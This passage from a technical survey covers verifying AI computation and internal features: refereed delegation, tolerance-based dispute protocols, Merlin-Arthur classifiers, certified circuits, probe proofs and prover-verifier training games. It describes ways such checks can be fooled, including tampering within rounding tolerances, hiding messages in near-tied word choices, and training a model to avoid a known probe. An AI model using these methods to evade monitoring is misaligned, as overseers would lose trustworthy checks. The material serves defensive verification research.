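On Llama-2-7B, the prover takes 5.8 milliseconds to make its commitment, while a zkLLM proof takes 388.3 seconds. Verification takes 12.44 milliseconds, compared with 2.36 seconds for zkLLM. The proof is about 3.4 MB, which is larger than zkLLM's.

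The guarantee is much weaker. Anchuri and colleagues formally analyse only a property they call other-model soundness, which covers a provider who honestly runs the wrong model. It requires that models with very different answers also have very different activations, and that the path test detect this difference. The chance of missing a substitution is at most the sum of the chances that each condition fails. These chances have to be estimated experimentally, because there is no theorem for how different two networks' activations must be. In tests on Llama-2-7B and on image classifiers, no substitute with very different behaviour passed.

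A provider could also run the right model and tamper with the result, or invent activations to fit the answer it wants. The team tried three such attacks, and all failed. They acknowledge, though, that subtler tampering with a language model's output could make detection very unlikely, and they leave soundness against arbitrary cheating as an open problem. In the path test, a wrong number affects only the checks that involve it, and each path skips most neurons. Sumcheck doesn't have this weakness, because one wrong number changes the extension at almost every point, so the verifier is very likely to encounter the error.

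That may be good enough when the provider has something to lose. If each query had a 1% chance of exposing a provider who always substitutes a cheaper model, 500 queries would expose it more than 99% of the time. An auditor can send that many, and a provider facing a large penalty may not want to risk cheating on even a few. Anchuri and colleagues also give a protocol for a client who can query two providers, at least one of them honest. The client searches for the step where the providers' computations first differ.

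## Finding the first wrong step when two providers disagree

A client who can ask two providers the same question doesn't need a proof from either. If the answers match, the client accepts. If they differ, a referee, who may be the client, finds one operation on which the providers disagree and recomputes only that. Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed this method, called refereed delegation, in papers published in 2011 and 2013. *Refereed Learning* (2025) traces the underlying model, a weak verifier with several provers of whom one is honest, to earlier work by Feige and colleagues. An accepted answer establishes the same claim as the cryptographic proofs in the last section, that the stated network gives this output on this input.

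### Twenty rounds for a million operations

Suppose a forward pass consists of a million operations in an agreed order. After each operation, a provider can compute a Merkle root of all the values so far, which serves as a short fingerprint of its progress. The providers start from the same input and weights, so their first fingerprints match. Their outputs differ, so their last ones don't. The referee then searches by bisection:

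1. It asks both providers for their fingerprint after operation 500,000.
2. If the fingerprints match, it continues with the second half of the computation. If they differ, it continues with the first half.
3. It repeats this at the midpoint of the remaining stretch until one operation is left.

Suppose one provider falsified operation 618,034 out of a million. The fingerprints match at 500,000, differ at 750,000 and 625,000, and match at 562,500. These four rounds narrow the dispute to 62,500 operations, and 20 rounds narrow it to one, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A billion operations would take 30 rounds.

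The providers now agree on everything before that operation and disagree about its result. The referee gets the operation's inputs, checks them against the fingerprint that both providers gave, recomputes the operation and rejects whoever got it wrong. Sending false fingerprints during the search doesn't help a dishonest provider. The remaining stretch always begins with a match and ends with a mismatch, so the search must end at an operation that the dishonest provider got wrong.

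Anchuri and colleagues apply the method to single neurons. Each provider commits to a list that pairs every activation with a hash of all the activations before it, and the referee ends by recomputing one neuron. Anchuri and colleagues prove that the referee always picks the correct claim if at least one provider is honest. The protocol relies on hashes, so it is an argument rather than a proof.

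The referee tosses no coins, because the honest provider's replies lead it to the error. The rounds mainly save communication. In a single message, each provider would have to send a million fingerprints, or 32 MB at 32 bytes each, where the search needs about 20. That matters most when the referee is a program on a blockchain, where every byte costs money. Arbitrum and Optimism, which process transactions outside the Ethereum blockchain, settle disputes this way. (Debate, the subject of a later section, narrows a dispute similarly when the steps need human judgment.)

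### When both providers cheat

Refereed delegation needs at least one honest provider, whereas sumcheck protects the verifier even when the only prover is dishonest. If both providers return the same wrong answer, there is no dispute and the referee never checks the computation. This could happen without collusion if both save money by running the same compressed version of the model. If they cheat in different ways, the search exposes one of them and the referee accepts the other's wrong answer.

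Adding providers makes it more likely that at least one is honest, but each has to run the whole computation. The providers also need to be independent, and Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues (2025) warn in *Verde* that those renting from the same data centre may fail together. Usually only one company has the weights of a closed model, which is why *FlashProve-Next* (2026) rejects the method for that case.

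Payments can partly replace the assumption of honesty. *Outsourcing Computation* (Kong, Peikert and colleagues, 2019) describes a scheme for two providers who care only about their own earnings after computing costs. Its payments make honest answers the profitable choice for both, so the client doesn't have to verify anything. The guarantee doesn't cover a provider with an outside reason to cheat, such as a bribe.

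### Verde

Verde adapts the search to neural networks, where a "state" can be many gigabytes and the natural unit is an operator, such as a whole matrix product. It covers both training and inference. In a training dispute, the referee first finds the step where the two runs diverged. The providers save only a few checkpoints at first, then rerun the disputed stretch and save more closely spaced ones. With 20 checkpoints per level, they repeat less than 6% of the training. Because each level has so few checkpoints, the referee collects all their hashes at once instead of halving the range each time.

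Within the disputed step, each provider sends a sequence of hashes, one per operator, covering the operator's type, connections, inputs and outputs. The referee opens the first pair of hashes that differ. If the providers disagree about which operator belongs there, the referee consults the client's description of the model. If they disagree about an input, the referee traces the input to its source and checks the hashes. The referee recomputes the operator only if they disagree about an output. Arun and colleagues estimate that recomputing one operator takes a hundredth of the resources needed to run the model.

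### Why honest machines disagree

All this assumes that honest providers get exactly the same numbers. On GPUs they often don't, because rounding after each addition can make the result depend on the order of the additions. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

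A matrix product adds up thousands of terms, in an order that varies. In *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, Cankaya (2026) traced the causes of differing results. An A100 chip adds products in blocks of eight, and other generations group them differently. Software splits long sums into pieces, and the split can change with the library version or the number of requests in a batch. Chips also approximate exponentials and square roots differently. Some programs let parallel threads add to a total in whatever order they finish, so even a single machine can give different results on repeated runs. Cankaya found this last problem only in certain routines for models with compressed integer weights. Otherwise, the same chip model, software and batch size gave identical bits.

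A referee who compares hashes can't tell a difference in the last digit from fraud. Two honest providers with different GPUs would probably disagree within the first few operations, and a referee who recomputed the disputed operation on a third machine might reject one or both.

### Making every bit match

Verde's remedy is RepOps, a library that fixes the order of additions. A GPU can still compute different entries of a matrix product in parallel, but it adds the terms of each entry one after another. Arun and colleagues measured the extra time compared with ordinary PyTorch, the standard software, at the same 32-bit precision:

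| Model | GPU | Extra time, inference | Extra time, training |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT (66 million parameters) | T4 | 74% | 258% |
| DistilBERT | A100, 40 GB | 84% | 312% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | T4 | 218% | 374% |
| Llama-3.1-1B | A100, 40 GB | 58% | 67% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | A100, 80 GB | 98% | 126% (fine-tuning) |

Two providers running Llama-3.1-8B this way do about four times the work of one ordinary run. Sable's proofs require far more, taking 41 to 50 times as long as generating the reply. But most deployed models use 16 bits or fewer, so the overhead of switching to RepOps would be higher. The 2025 version also ran on only one GPU at a time.

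Gensyn, the company behind Verde, has since built RepOps into a tool for running language models. Gensyn says in its documentation that the tool produces identical bits on all supported hardware, and Ortega, Decker and Boneville describe the receipt that each run also produces, which another party can check by repeating the job. Integer arithmetic avoids the ordering problem because integer sums are the same in any order as long as they don't overflow. *Deterministic, Reproducible Inference in Exact Integer Arithmetic* (2026) reports bit-identical results across different hardware, including for a frontier mixture-of-experts model.

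Cankaya argues that providers can keep their fast software if they record the chip model, the exact weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the batch size. An emulator on an ordinary processor can then repeat every rounding. For Qwen3-4B, the emulator reproduced the feed-forward blocks exactly as four GPU models compute them, and it matched all 71 million values checked in an attention block at 4,000 tokens. A referee without a GPU could use such an emulator to recompute a disputed operation just as the accused provider's chip would have.

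An auditor could also use the emulator on a single provider. If the provider misreports 0.1% of its responses, checking 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of catching at least one. Cankaya estimates that doing this daily for a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token would take at least 30 server processors. The emulator so far covers only inference on NVIDIA chips and doesn't handle mixture-of-experts models.

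### Accepting a range of error

The alternative is to let honest results differ slightly. Yao, Su and colleagues (2025), in *TAO*, do this with two kinds of limit. The first comes from the rules of floating-point arithmetic. If *u* is the largest relative error of one rounding (2⁻²⁴ at 32 bits), then adding *n* numbers one by one gives an error of at most

(*n* − 1)*u* / (1 − (*n* − 1)*u*) × the sum of their absolute values.

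For a sum of 4,096 numbers, the worst-case limit on rounding error is 0.024% of the sum of their absolute values. But rounding errors partly cancel. If they are independent and average zero, the total error stays below about 0.0015% of the sum of absolute values with a probability of at least 99.93%. TAO uses this tighter, probabilistic limit.

The second kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran each model on 50 inputs on four types of GPU, recorded how much each operator's results varied between GPUs, and multiplied the largest differences by three to set the limits. For transformers, the measured errors are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical limits.

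A provider posts its answer along with a commitment, and the answer stands unless someone challenges it within a set time. If someone does, the provider divides the disputed computation into slices and commits to the inputs and outputs of each. The challenger reruns the slices and picks the first one whose outputs differ from its own by more than the measured limits. It compares the numbers rather than their hashes because slightly different numbers have completely different hashes. The two repeat this process within the chosen slice until a single operator remains. A result outside the operator's theoretical range proves the provider wrong. If the result is within that range, a committee recomputes the operator and votes on whether the provider's result meets the measured limits. The protocol therefore needs an honest majority on the committee and someone willing to challenge.

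In tests on ResNet-152, BERT-large, Qwen3-8B and the image generator Stable Diffusion, disputes took 11 to 13 rounds of halving and required the challenger to do as much computation as 0.39 to 1.24 forward passes. Without a dispute, the required settings slowed Qwen3-8B by 0.3%. Someone still has to rerun an answer to notice that it is wrong, so the system relies on deposits that cheaters forfeit. If 5% of answers are checked, the penalty has to exceed 20 times what a provider saves by cheating.

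### How much room a tolerance leaves

A dishonest provider can add an error to every operator's output, keeping each one small enough to stay within the limits, and choose the errors so that together they change the answer. Yao and colleagues tested this with an attacker who knew the model, the input and the limits, and used gradients to push the model towards a chosen wrong answer. They sorted the target answers into five groups by how far behind the original answer they started. The table shows the highest success rate in any group.

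| Model | Worst-case limit | Probabilistic limit | Measured limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-large | 58.6% | 0% | 0% |
| ResNet-152 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.6% | 2.4% | 0% |

The limit with the strongest mathematical guarantee is thus the easiest to exploit. The measured limits held even when the team made them three times wider, and they caused no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs. However, their safety has been shown only by experiment, against one method of attack, and new hardware or software requires new measurements.

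The zeros for Qwen3-8B also depend on the choice of targets. The attacker had to promote a token picked at random from each group, and these tokens typically started at least 18 logits below the top token. (Logits are the scores a model turns into probabilities.) Under the tightest measured limits, the attack narrowed the gap by only about 0.8 logits on average. That is far too little to promote a random token, but it would be enough to promote the runner-up wherever the top token is less than about twice as likely, which is common in ordinary text. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that tolerated differences can flip close choices, and they propose a tie-breaking rule fixed in advance.

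Near-ties between words matter because a provider could use them to hide a message in the text, encoding each bit by which of the two words it picks. Cankaya notes that statistical checks can limit this leak but not stop it, and counts this as a reason to require results that match bit for bit.

Lower precision makes deliberate changes harder to distinguish from rounding differences. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, studied a single provider whose processor has a protected area that recomputes random samples of its work. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the changes needed to alter an answer were often no larger than honest rounding differences, so no threshold could reliably separate the two. With 32 bits, honest differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, well below the smallest successful attack. TAO's tests all used 32 bits. Jin and colleagues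 note that a provider would rarely have time to compute such an attack while a user waits for a reply, but they don't count this as a security guarantee and recommend at least 32 bits for checking inference.

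## Certifying which internal features a decision used

A proof of the forward pass can't show whether a network approved a program because of its code or because of a comment reading "tested and approved". One way to find out is to build a classifier that sees only the features a prover shows it, and to measure how informative those features are. Another is to prove statements about the parts of a network.

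### Showing a classifier one piece of the input

*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) describes a classifier built from three programs. Arthur, the verifier, receives a small part of the input and either names a class or answers "don't know". Merlin, the prover, picks a part that supports the correct class. Morgana, a hostile prover, picks a part that might lead Arthur to the wrong class. Arthur isn't told which prover picked the part.

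Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur could settle on a code. Suppose the classes are boats and islands, and every picture contains both sea and sky. Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island. Arthur would always be right, although neither patch carries any information about the class. Morgana can exploit this code by showing Arthur the sky from a picture of a boat. Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both patches, and then Merlin has to find a feature that distinguishes the classes, such as a hull.

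When the classifier is in use, Merlin's only reply is the part he shows Arthur. Since Arthur sees nothing else, the decision can only have used that part.

### The bound

The guarantee concerns the precision of Merlin's features. When Merlin shows a feature of a random picture, precision is the probability that another random picture containing that feature belongs to the same class. With two equally common classes, a precision of 50% means the feature is useless for predicting the class.

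Let *c* be the completeness error, the rate at which Arthur fails to name the right class from Merlin's feature. Let *s* be the soundness error, the rate at which Morgana gets Arthur to name the wrong class. Each is the rate for whichever class is worse, and anyone with test data can estimate both. Wäldchen and colleagues prove that

precision ≥ 1 − *c* − (*κ*/*α*)*s* / (1 − *c* + (*κ*/*α*)*s*/*B*).

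*B* is the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller. *κ* describes the data, and *α* describes the relative strength of the provers.

A second inequality converts the lower bound on precision, *p*, into a lower bound on information. If *p* is at least 50%, Merlin's feature carries on average at least *H* − *h*(*p*) bits about the class, where *H* is the uncertainty about the class before seeing the feature and *h*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*). For balanced classes, *H* is 1 bit. If both errors are 10% and *κ*, *α* and *B* are all 1, precision is at least 80% and the feature carries at least 0.28 bits. If *κ*/*α* is 6 instead, the bound on precision falls to 50% and the bound on information falls to 0 bits.

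### Why the errors alone are not enough

The asymmetric feature correlation, *κ*, describes data in which a set of features is bunched together in one class and spread out in the other. Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate it with 14 pictures. Class 1 has six pictures with one fish each and a seventh with six fruits. Class 2 has six pictures with one fruit each and a seventh with all six fish. Merlin shows a fish for class 1 and a fruit for class 2, and Arthur names the matching class. This strategy fails only on the two crowded pictures, so both errors are 1/7. Yet each fish appears once in each class, so its precision is 50%.

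Here, *κ* depends only on the pictures that contain fish. A given fish appears in all of these pictures in class 2 but in one of six in class 1, so the ratio is 6. In general, *κ* is the largest such ratio over all sets of features and both classes, averaged over the pictures that contain a feature from the set. Without *κ*, the formula would give a false lower bound of 71% on precision in this example. Including *κ* = 6 lowers the bound to 36%, which is correct.

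The relative success rate, *α*, accounts for a weak Morgana. If Morgana always showed a blank patch, Arthur would never name the wrong class and the soundness error would be zero, but the code of sea and sky would go undetected. For each class, the calculation uses the inputs that contain a feature Merlin uses successfully for that class. It divides Morgana's success rate on such inputs from the other class by Merlin's success rate on those from that class, and *α* is the lower of the two classes' results. If Morgana never succeeds where Merlin's features are available, *α* = 0 and the bound gives no guarantee.

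In an ordinary interactive proof, soundness covers every possible prover. Here, the measured soundness covers only one particular Morgana, and *α* has to account for the difference. An exhaustive search would remove the doubt, and it is feasible on small data, since there are only 3,432 ways to choose seven of 14 attributes. It isn't feasible for images, so Wäldchen and colleagues argue that *α* should be reasonably large if Morgana uses at least as powerful an algorithm as Merlin. They have no way to confirm that a dataset has a small *κ*. *κ* can't exceed the number of features in one input, but if any set of pixels counts as a feature, that limit is about 2⁷⁸⁴ for a 784-pixel image.

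### Two small experiments

Wäldchen and colleagues tested whether Merlin could hide discrimination, using census records with 12 attributes. They trained the classifier to accept only men, with Merlin showing a single attribute and paying a penalty for showing "sex". When training ignored soundness, Merlin signalled sex indirectly by showing education for men and working hours for women. When training required soundness of at least 90%, Merlin showed "sex" openly despite the same penalty. A penalty about three times larger made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45%, so the discrimination stopped.

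They had first removed marital status and relationship from the records, because both correlate strongly with sex and Merlin could have used them to communicate sex without any code. The method reveals which attributes carry the information, but people still have to decide whether using them is discrimination.

The other experiment compared the bound with measured precision on two MNIST tasks, distinguishing handwritten 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s. In one example, 13 images shared the feature that Merlin showed for a 4, and all were 4s. In another, all 16 images with the chosen feature were 2s. The bound stayed below the measured precision in every setup, which is some evidence that *κ* and *α* were harmless here. The bound was close to the measured precision when Merlin could show many pixels and fell sharply when Merlin could show only a few.

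### Concepts and retrieved passages

Choosing among pixels scales badly, so in *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) had Merlin and Morgana choose among concepts instead. For photographs, a separate network scores each image against a vocabulary of phrases, and a prover sends 32 of those scores to Arthur. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, Arthur named the right class from Merlin's concepts 67.0% of the time, with 99.9% soundness. The pixel version was right 35.1% of the time and an ordinary network 76.0%.

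These concepts are closer to internal features, but the theory gives less support. Turan and colleagues note that *κ* and *α* can't in general be estimated from data. Measuring precision directly also requires the same feature to recur in many images, which rarely happens with continuous scores. Turan and colleagues use the bound to motivate their measurements but don't calculate it.

For language models, the shown part can be text. In *Bounding Hallucinations*, Deiseroth, Höth and colleagues (2025) trained three models with 1 to 4 billion parameters to answer questions from retrieved passages after Merlin or Morgana had masked 60% of the text. To choose what to mask, each prover runs the model once per word or sentence, because trying every combination would take exponentially many runs. On the HotpotQA questions that a model could answer from the full passage, ordinary fine-tuning gave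 a soundness of 24–28%, while training with both provers gave 90–92%. With *κ*, *α* and *B* all set to 1 in the formula, the resulting information bounds were 0.31 to 0.37 bits out of 1. These bounds concern the model's use of the passage and don't cover anything inside the model.

### Circuits that hold over a whole region

Interpretability researchers often explain a network's behaviour with a circuit, a subset of its components that they believe performs the task. They usually test a circuit by fixing all other components at constant values and checking on some examples whether the output stays about the same. The circuit may still fail on inputs outside those examples.

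Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, used proofs instead of examples. They joined each network to a copy of its circuit so that both received the same input, then used a neural network verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. This program tries to prove a property for every input in a continuous region, here all small changes to a set of images. It searches for the proof itself, without an untrusted prover or rounds of interaction.

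The search for a circuit starts with the full network and removes one component at a time, keeping each removal only if the remaining circuit still passes a check. Hadad and colleagues ran the search with checks based on sampled inputs and with checks based on proofs, then tested how many of the circuits found by sampling held over the whole region.

| Images | Sampled circuits that held | Time per circuit, sampling | Time per circuit, proof | Average size, sampling / proof |
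|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (objects) | 46.5% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s | 16.5 / 19.2 filters |
| MNIST (digits) | 19.2% | 0.31 s | 612 s | 12.6 / 15.8 neurons |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 27.6% | 0.11 s | 991 s | 28.9 / 29.6 filters |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 9.5% | 0.01 s | 180 s | 5.8 / 6.8 filters |

All the proved circuits held, but each took from minutes to most of an hour to compute, and the vision networks were far smaller than a language model. Hadad and colleagues also proved a stronger guarantee, in which the circuit keeps its output while the other components take any values that inputs in the region could produce. This took about 90 minutes per circuit on CIFAR-10.

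Even a circuit proved to reproduce a network's output may not be the one the network used. Hadad and colleagues give a toy network with two input bits, *x* and *y*, whose output is the exclusive-or of six parts: *y*, *x*, *x*, *x*⊕*y*, *x*⊕*y* and *y*⊕*y*. (The exclusive-or, ⊕, of several bits is 1 if an odd number of them are 1.) The last five parts cancel, so the output is always *y*, and the first part alone is a circuit that reproduces it. But the second and fourth parts, which don't overlap with that circuit, also give *x*⊕*x*⊕*y* = *y*. Proving that either circuit reproduces the output can't show which one the network relied on, or whether that question has an answer.

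### A quote-closing circuit at GPT-2 scale

In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) certified a circuit for choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to close a quotation, in a language model about the size of GPT-2. Somani first looked for a circuit in the trained model. The best small candidate, with 17 connections, failed on one of 512 new prompts. For the similar task of closing brackets, the only circuit that passed used all 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.

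He therefore rebuilt the model to make a proof possible. Before the search, he had already trained it with simpler versions of some operations and removed its normalization steps. He now replaced an attention head with a short program that chooses which earlier tokens to read. He then adjusted only the weights attached to such programs. The circuit runs from the token embeddings through one feed-forward layer and the program to the output. For this circuit, exact arithmetic established four properties over a fixed list of 1,280 prompts:

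- It chooses the same quotation mark as a simple reference program on all 1,280.
- Changes to the quoted content that should not matter never change the choice.
- Each of the three connections is necessary, because deleting it changes the choice on 640 prompts.
- The choice survives any change of up to 0.01 in each of the numbers that feed the output step.

Checking everything took 66.61 seconds, while an earlier method needed about 494 seconds just to set up a single prompt. The rebuilding made the model slightly worse at predicting text.

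Somani states that the proof covers the rebuilt model, these prompts and the choice between two tokens. He also reports that a solver found an error on an input outside the list. Before replacing a head with the program, Somani switched off the two attention heads that the search had selected, including the one he later replaced. The full model still chose correctly on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts. It had a backup route around those heads, and the rebuilt model kept it. With the whole selected circuit switched off, the model chose correctly on only 710 prompts, not much better than chance. The certified circuit can do the task alone, but the full model rarely needs the program to answer correctly. Even on the listed prompts, this limits what the proof can show about which features the full model used.

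Understanding a mechanism can also reduce the computation needed to prove a claim about a model's behaviour. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 one-layer transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a model on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 2⁴⁷ operations and gives its exact accuracy, 99.92% on average. A proof that treats the model's main pathways separately takes 2²⁵ operations and guarantees 95.3%. Using more of the mechanism, in which the model attends most to the largest number and copies it, reduces the work to 2²¹ operations but guarantees only 70.2%. The proof must allow for the worst case in whatever the explanation leaves out, and Gross and colleagues found that these worst cases compound across components. These proofs still certify the model's accuracy,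 and use the explanation to reduce the computation.

### Turning a probe into a checkable claim

None of this uses several rounds. The following hypothetical example, which is not from a published protocol, shows what multiple rounds could add.

A linear probe is a list of weights, one for each activation at some layer. Its reading is the dot product of the weights and the activations, and researchers train it so that a high reading indicates some property, such as that the model represents the code as broken. Suppose a provider claims that such a probe read below 20 when the model approved a program. The probe is one more neuron, so proving the claim adds one dot product and one comparison to the proof of the forward pass.

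Probe weights of 1, −1, 0 and 2 give a reading of 12 on the activations 2, 0, 1 and 5 from the earlier sumcheck example. To show that this is below 20, the prover computes 19 − 12 = 7 and proves that 7 appears in a table of the numbers 0 to 31. A reading of 25 would give −6, which is 95 modulo 101 and isn't in the table. This works as long as the reading can't fall below −12, where the difference would be too large for the table, or rise above 88, where the difference could wrap around into it. In Qwen2.5-32B the dot product would have 5,120 terms and take 13 rounds of sumcheck, a negligible addition to the proof.

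Suppose the provider claims that the reading stays below 20 on all of 1,280 prompts. A verifier that checked 50 at random would miss a single violation 96% of the time. Instead, the prover can treat the prompts as another dimension of the computation. Padding the list to 2,048, or 2¹¹, adds 11 variables, and a sumcheck over them takes 11 more rounds. Each round halves the list, so the verifier covers every prompt without checking the readings one by one, though it does have to read the prompts. It would almost certainly catch a single false reading.

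The prover gets no such saving, because it has to run the model on every prompt and prove the results. If each prompt had 100 tokens and the proving time per token matched Sable's on Qwen2.5-32B, the proof would take about 48 minutes on one GPU and cost about $2. Soundness would be the same as for the forward pass.

The verifier should choose the probe and reveal it only after the provider has committed to the weights. If the provider chose the probe, it could pick one that always reads low. If it knew the verifier's probe before committing, it could train the model to avoid triggering it.

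*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a proof of a related claim. The prover commits to a model's weights and proves the value of a training objective on a public set of texts, without revealing the weights or activations. Proving a statement about probe readings instead would need the extra steps above.

### What a certified reading leaves open

A proof of this kind certifies the probe's reading, but it can't establish that the probe measures what its label says. Suppose that in the probe's training examples, most working programs carried the comment "tested and approved" and most broken ones didn't. The probe might then respond to the absence of the comment rather than to bugs, in which case it would read low on a broken program that included the comment. The verifier would correctly accept the proof, but it would be a mistake to conclude from the low reading that the model had detected no problem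 in the code.

Even a correctly labeled probe may detect something the model doesn't use. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point and requires a mechanistic explanation to be testable by intervention. The prover could also make an intervention checkable by proving two forward passes, one ordinary and one with the activations changed along the probe's direction. The verifier would then compare the outputs. This would take roughly twice as much computation as proving one pass.

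The verifier would then know what the change did to the output, but would still need assumptions to judge whether the decision used the feature. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists several that researchers often leave unstated, including that the components under study account for every causal pathway and that the intervention doesn't activate a dormant pathway. The backup route in Somani's model shows why the first assumption can fail. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) adds that a feature's label and its effect on the output can both look right even when the unmodified model doesn't use the feature in that way.

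Labels can also be unstable. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites a layer's activations as a short list of active features, and another model usually labels each feature by summarising the texts that activate it. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, replaced one word in each sentence with a synonym and checked whether the 20 most active features changed. Averaged over GPT-2's layers, only about 11 of the 20 stayed the same. In one example, a small rewording changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture, so an auditor who relied on the labels would have let a dangerous request through.

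Part of this instability comes from GPT-2 itself, which changed its predicted next word for 21% of these small rewordings. Ladner and Althoff also proved limits on how much an autoencoder's output can differ from the real activations when synonyms replace words. Retraining one autoencoder with such proofs in mind reduced the limit by about 90%, but they could still guarantee only that two or three of the top 20 features would stay. The proofs cover one layer at a time and don't yet connect into a proof for the whole model.

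As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a test of a multi-round protocol on the internal features of a large model. In the closest work, a verifier questions a model without examining its internal features. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has one language model question another over several rounds to decide whether to report an answer, and acknowledges that the formal guarantees of interactive proofs don't apply. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) uses a human verifier who sees only the model's replies.

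## Protocols that neural networks learn by training

A forward pass is arithmetic, so a protocol's designer can work out the verifier's queries in advance. This is harder for a claim with no formal specification, such as "this code does what the customer asked". The verifier can instead learn its queries from labelled examples, by playing a training game against a prover that is rewarded whenever the verifier accepts. A protocol learned this way certifies at most that the answer is right, not how the prover reached it.

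### One message and one decision

*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) introduced the simplest version of the game. The prover reads the input and sends one message. The verifier reads both and outputs a probability that the claim is true. Training adjusts each network to lower its loss. The verifier's loss is −log of the probability it assigned to the correct answer. The prover's loss is −log of the probability the verifier assigned to "true", even when the claim is false. The prover therefore lowers its loss by helping the verifier recognize true claims and by misleading it about false ones.

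Researchers hope that training will bring the two networks to an equilibrium that is a sound protocol. Whether it does depends on the order of play. Anil and colleagues analysed eight orders, which differ in which player chooses a strategy first and when the players learn the claim the verifier must judge.

| Order of play | Number of orders | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier commits to a strategy before the prover does and before learning the claim | 2 | The equilibria are exactly the complete and sound protocols |
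| Both choose at once, before learning the claim | 1 | Every complete and sound protocol is an equilibrium, but so are some useless ones |
| The prover commits first, then the verifier, and then they learn the claim | 1 | The prover sends messages that carry no information |
| The verifier learns the claim before it chooses | 4 | The verifier picks the right answer to that one claim and ignores the prover |

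When both choose at once, the verifier might ignore all messages while the prover sends nonsense. Neither can do better by changing alone, so they stay there. (An outcome with this property is a Nash equilibrium.)

A prover that has to commit first does best by sending uninformative messages. Suppose half the claims are true. If the messages reveal which ones, the verifier might give the true claims a probability of 99% and the false ones 1%, and the prover's average loss is 2.3. The loss falls to 0.7 if the messages reveal nothing, because the verifier then gives every claim 50%.

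In one experiment, the verifier had to report the colour of a small plus sign hidden in a 10-by-10 grid of red and blue pixels. It could look at only part of the grid, and the prover's message guided where it looked. After training, the prover pointed to the plus if the plus had the colour the prover was arguing for. Otherwise, it pointed to the most convincing patch it could find.

High accuracy during training would not show that such a verifier is sound, because the verifier may have learned to recognise false claims by some quirk of this prover's messages. Anil and colleagues froze the verifier and attacked it, first by training the prover further and then by optimising the messages directly. The verifier still accepted the true claims, and it rejected all false claims in the first attack and about 99% in the second. A verifier trained with a prover that always cooperated accepted every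 false claim. These attacks test soundness much better than accuracy does, but convincing proofs of false claims might exist that neither attack found.

### Equilibria that are not proofs

The match between verifier-first equilibria and sound protocols assumes that the verifier has some strategy that never makes a mistake, but most interactive proofs have a small chance of error. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that, when errors are possible, an equilibrium of the one-message game need not be a valid protocol, and vice versa. One cause is that the loss is an average over claims, while completeness and soundness depend on the worst claim.

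A small example, different from theirs, shows how this happens. Suppose the prover sends one proof for each half of a program, and any proof for a half with a bug fails when checked. The verifier has time to check only one proof. If it picks one at random, it accepts every correct program and catches each faulty one half the time. This is a valid protocol, and repeating it makes the error as small as anyone likes.

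Now suppose that 30% of the programs in the training data are correct, 60% have a bug in the first half and 10% have a bug in the second. The strategy with the lowest average loss is to check the first half 75% of the time and otherwise reject the program without checking it. Its loss is 0.22, compared with 0.49 for checking a random half. This verifier catches every bug in the first half, but it accepts 75% of both the correct programs and those with a bug in the second half, so repeating the check doesn't help distinguish them.

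### A game with questions

In *Neural Interactive Proofs*, Hammond and Adam-Day change both the loss and the conversation. The verifier and the prover now take turns, and the verifier decides when it has asked enough. Let *c* be the probability that the verifier rejects a true claim, taken for the true claim where this is highest. Let *s* be the probability that it accepts a false claim, again for the worst one. The losses are:

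verifier's loss = *c* + *s*

prover's loss = *c* − *s*

In the example with two halves, the verifier's loss is now lowest when it never rejects without looking and checks each half 50% of the time, whatever the proportions in the training data. This gives *c* = 0 and *s* = ½.

The verifier still has to commit first. Against a fixed verifier, the best prover can tell true claims from false ones and behave differently on each, so it makes *c* as low and *s* as high as that verifier allows. These are the verifier's completeness and soundness errors, which means that minimising *c* + *s* against this prover is a search for the best protocol. If the verifier and prover chose at the same time, they could get stuck with a verifier that always rejects and a prover that sends nothing useful. Then *c* = 1 and *s* = 0, and neither gains by changing alone.

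In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player commits first and the other responds as well as possible. Hammond and Adam-Day prove that a pair of strategies is a valid interactive proof if and only if it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. The approximation can be loose, because a valid protocol's two errors need only add up to less than 1. The theorem means that one can find a protocol by finding such an equilibrium, but it gives no method for doing so.

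The game also has a version with two isolated provers that share the same loss, and a similar theorem holds for it.

A zero-knowledge version adds two verifiers. One is trained to extract extra information from the prover. The other, the simulator, is given only whether the claim is true and is trained to produce the same conversations without the prover. The prover is penalized for any difference between the real and simulated conversations. This penalty must rank below the prover's main objective, because otherwise the prover could avoid it by always sending the same message. Such a protocol could let people question a model without learning enough to copy it.

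### Seven protocols on paper

Hammond and Adam-Day compare these games with two earlier designs: the Merlin-Arthur classifiers described in the last section and debate between two models. A turn here is one message or the final decision, so a round takes two turns.

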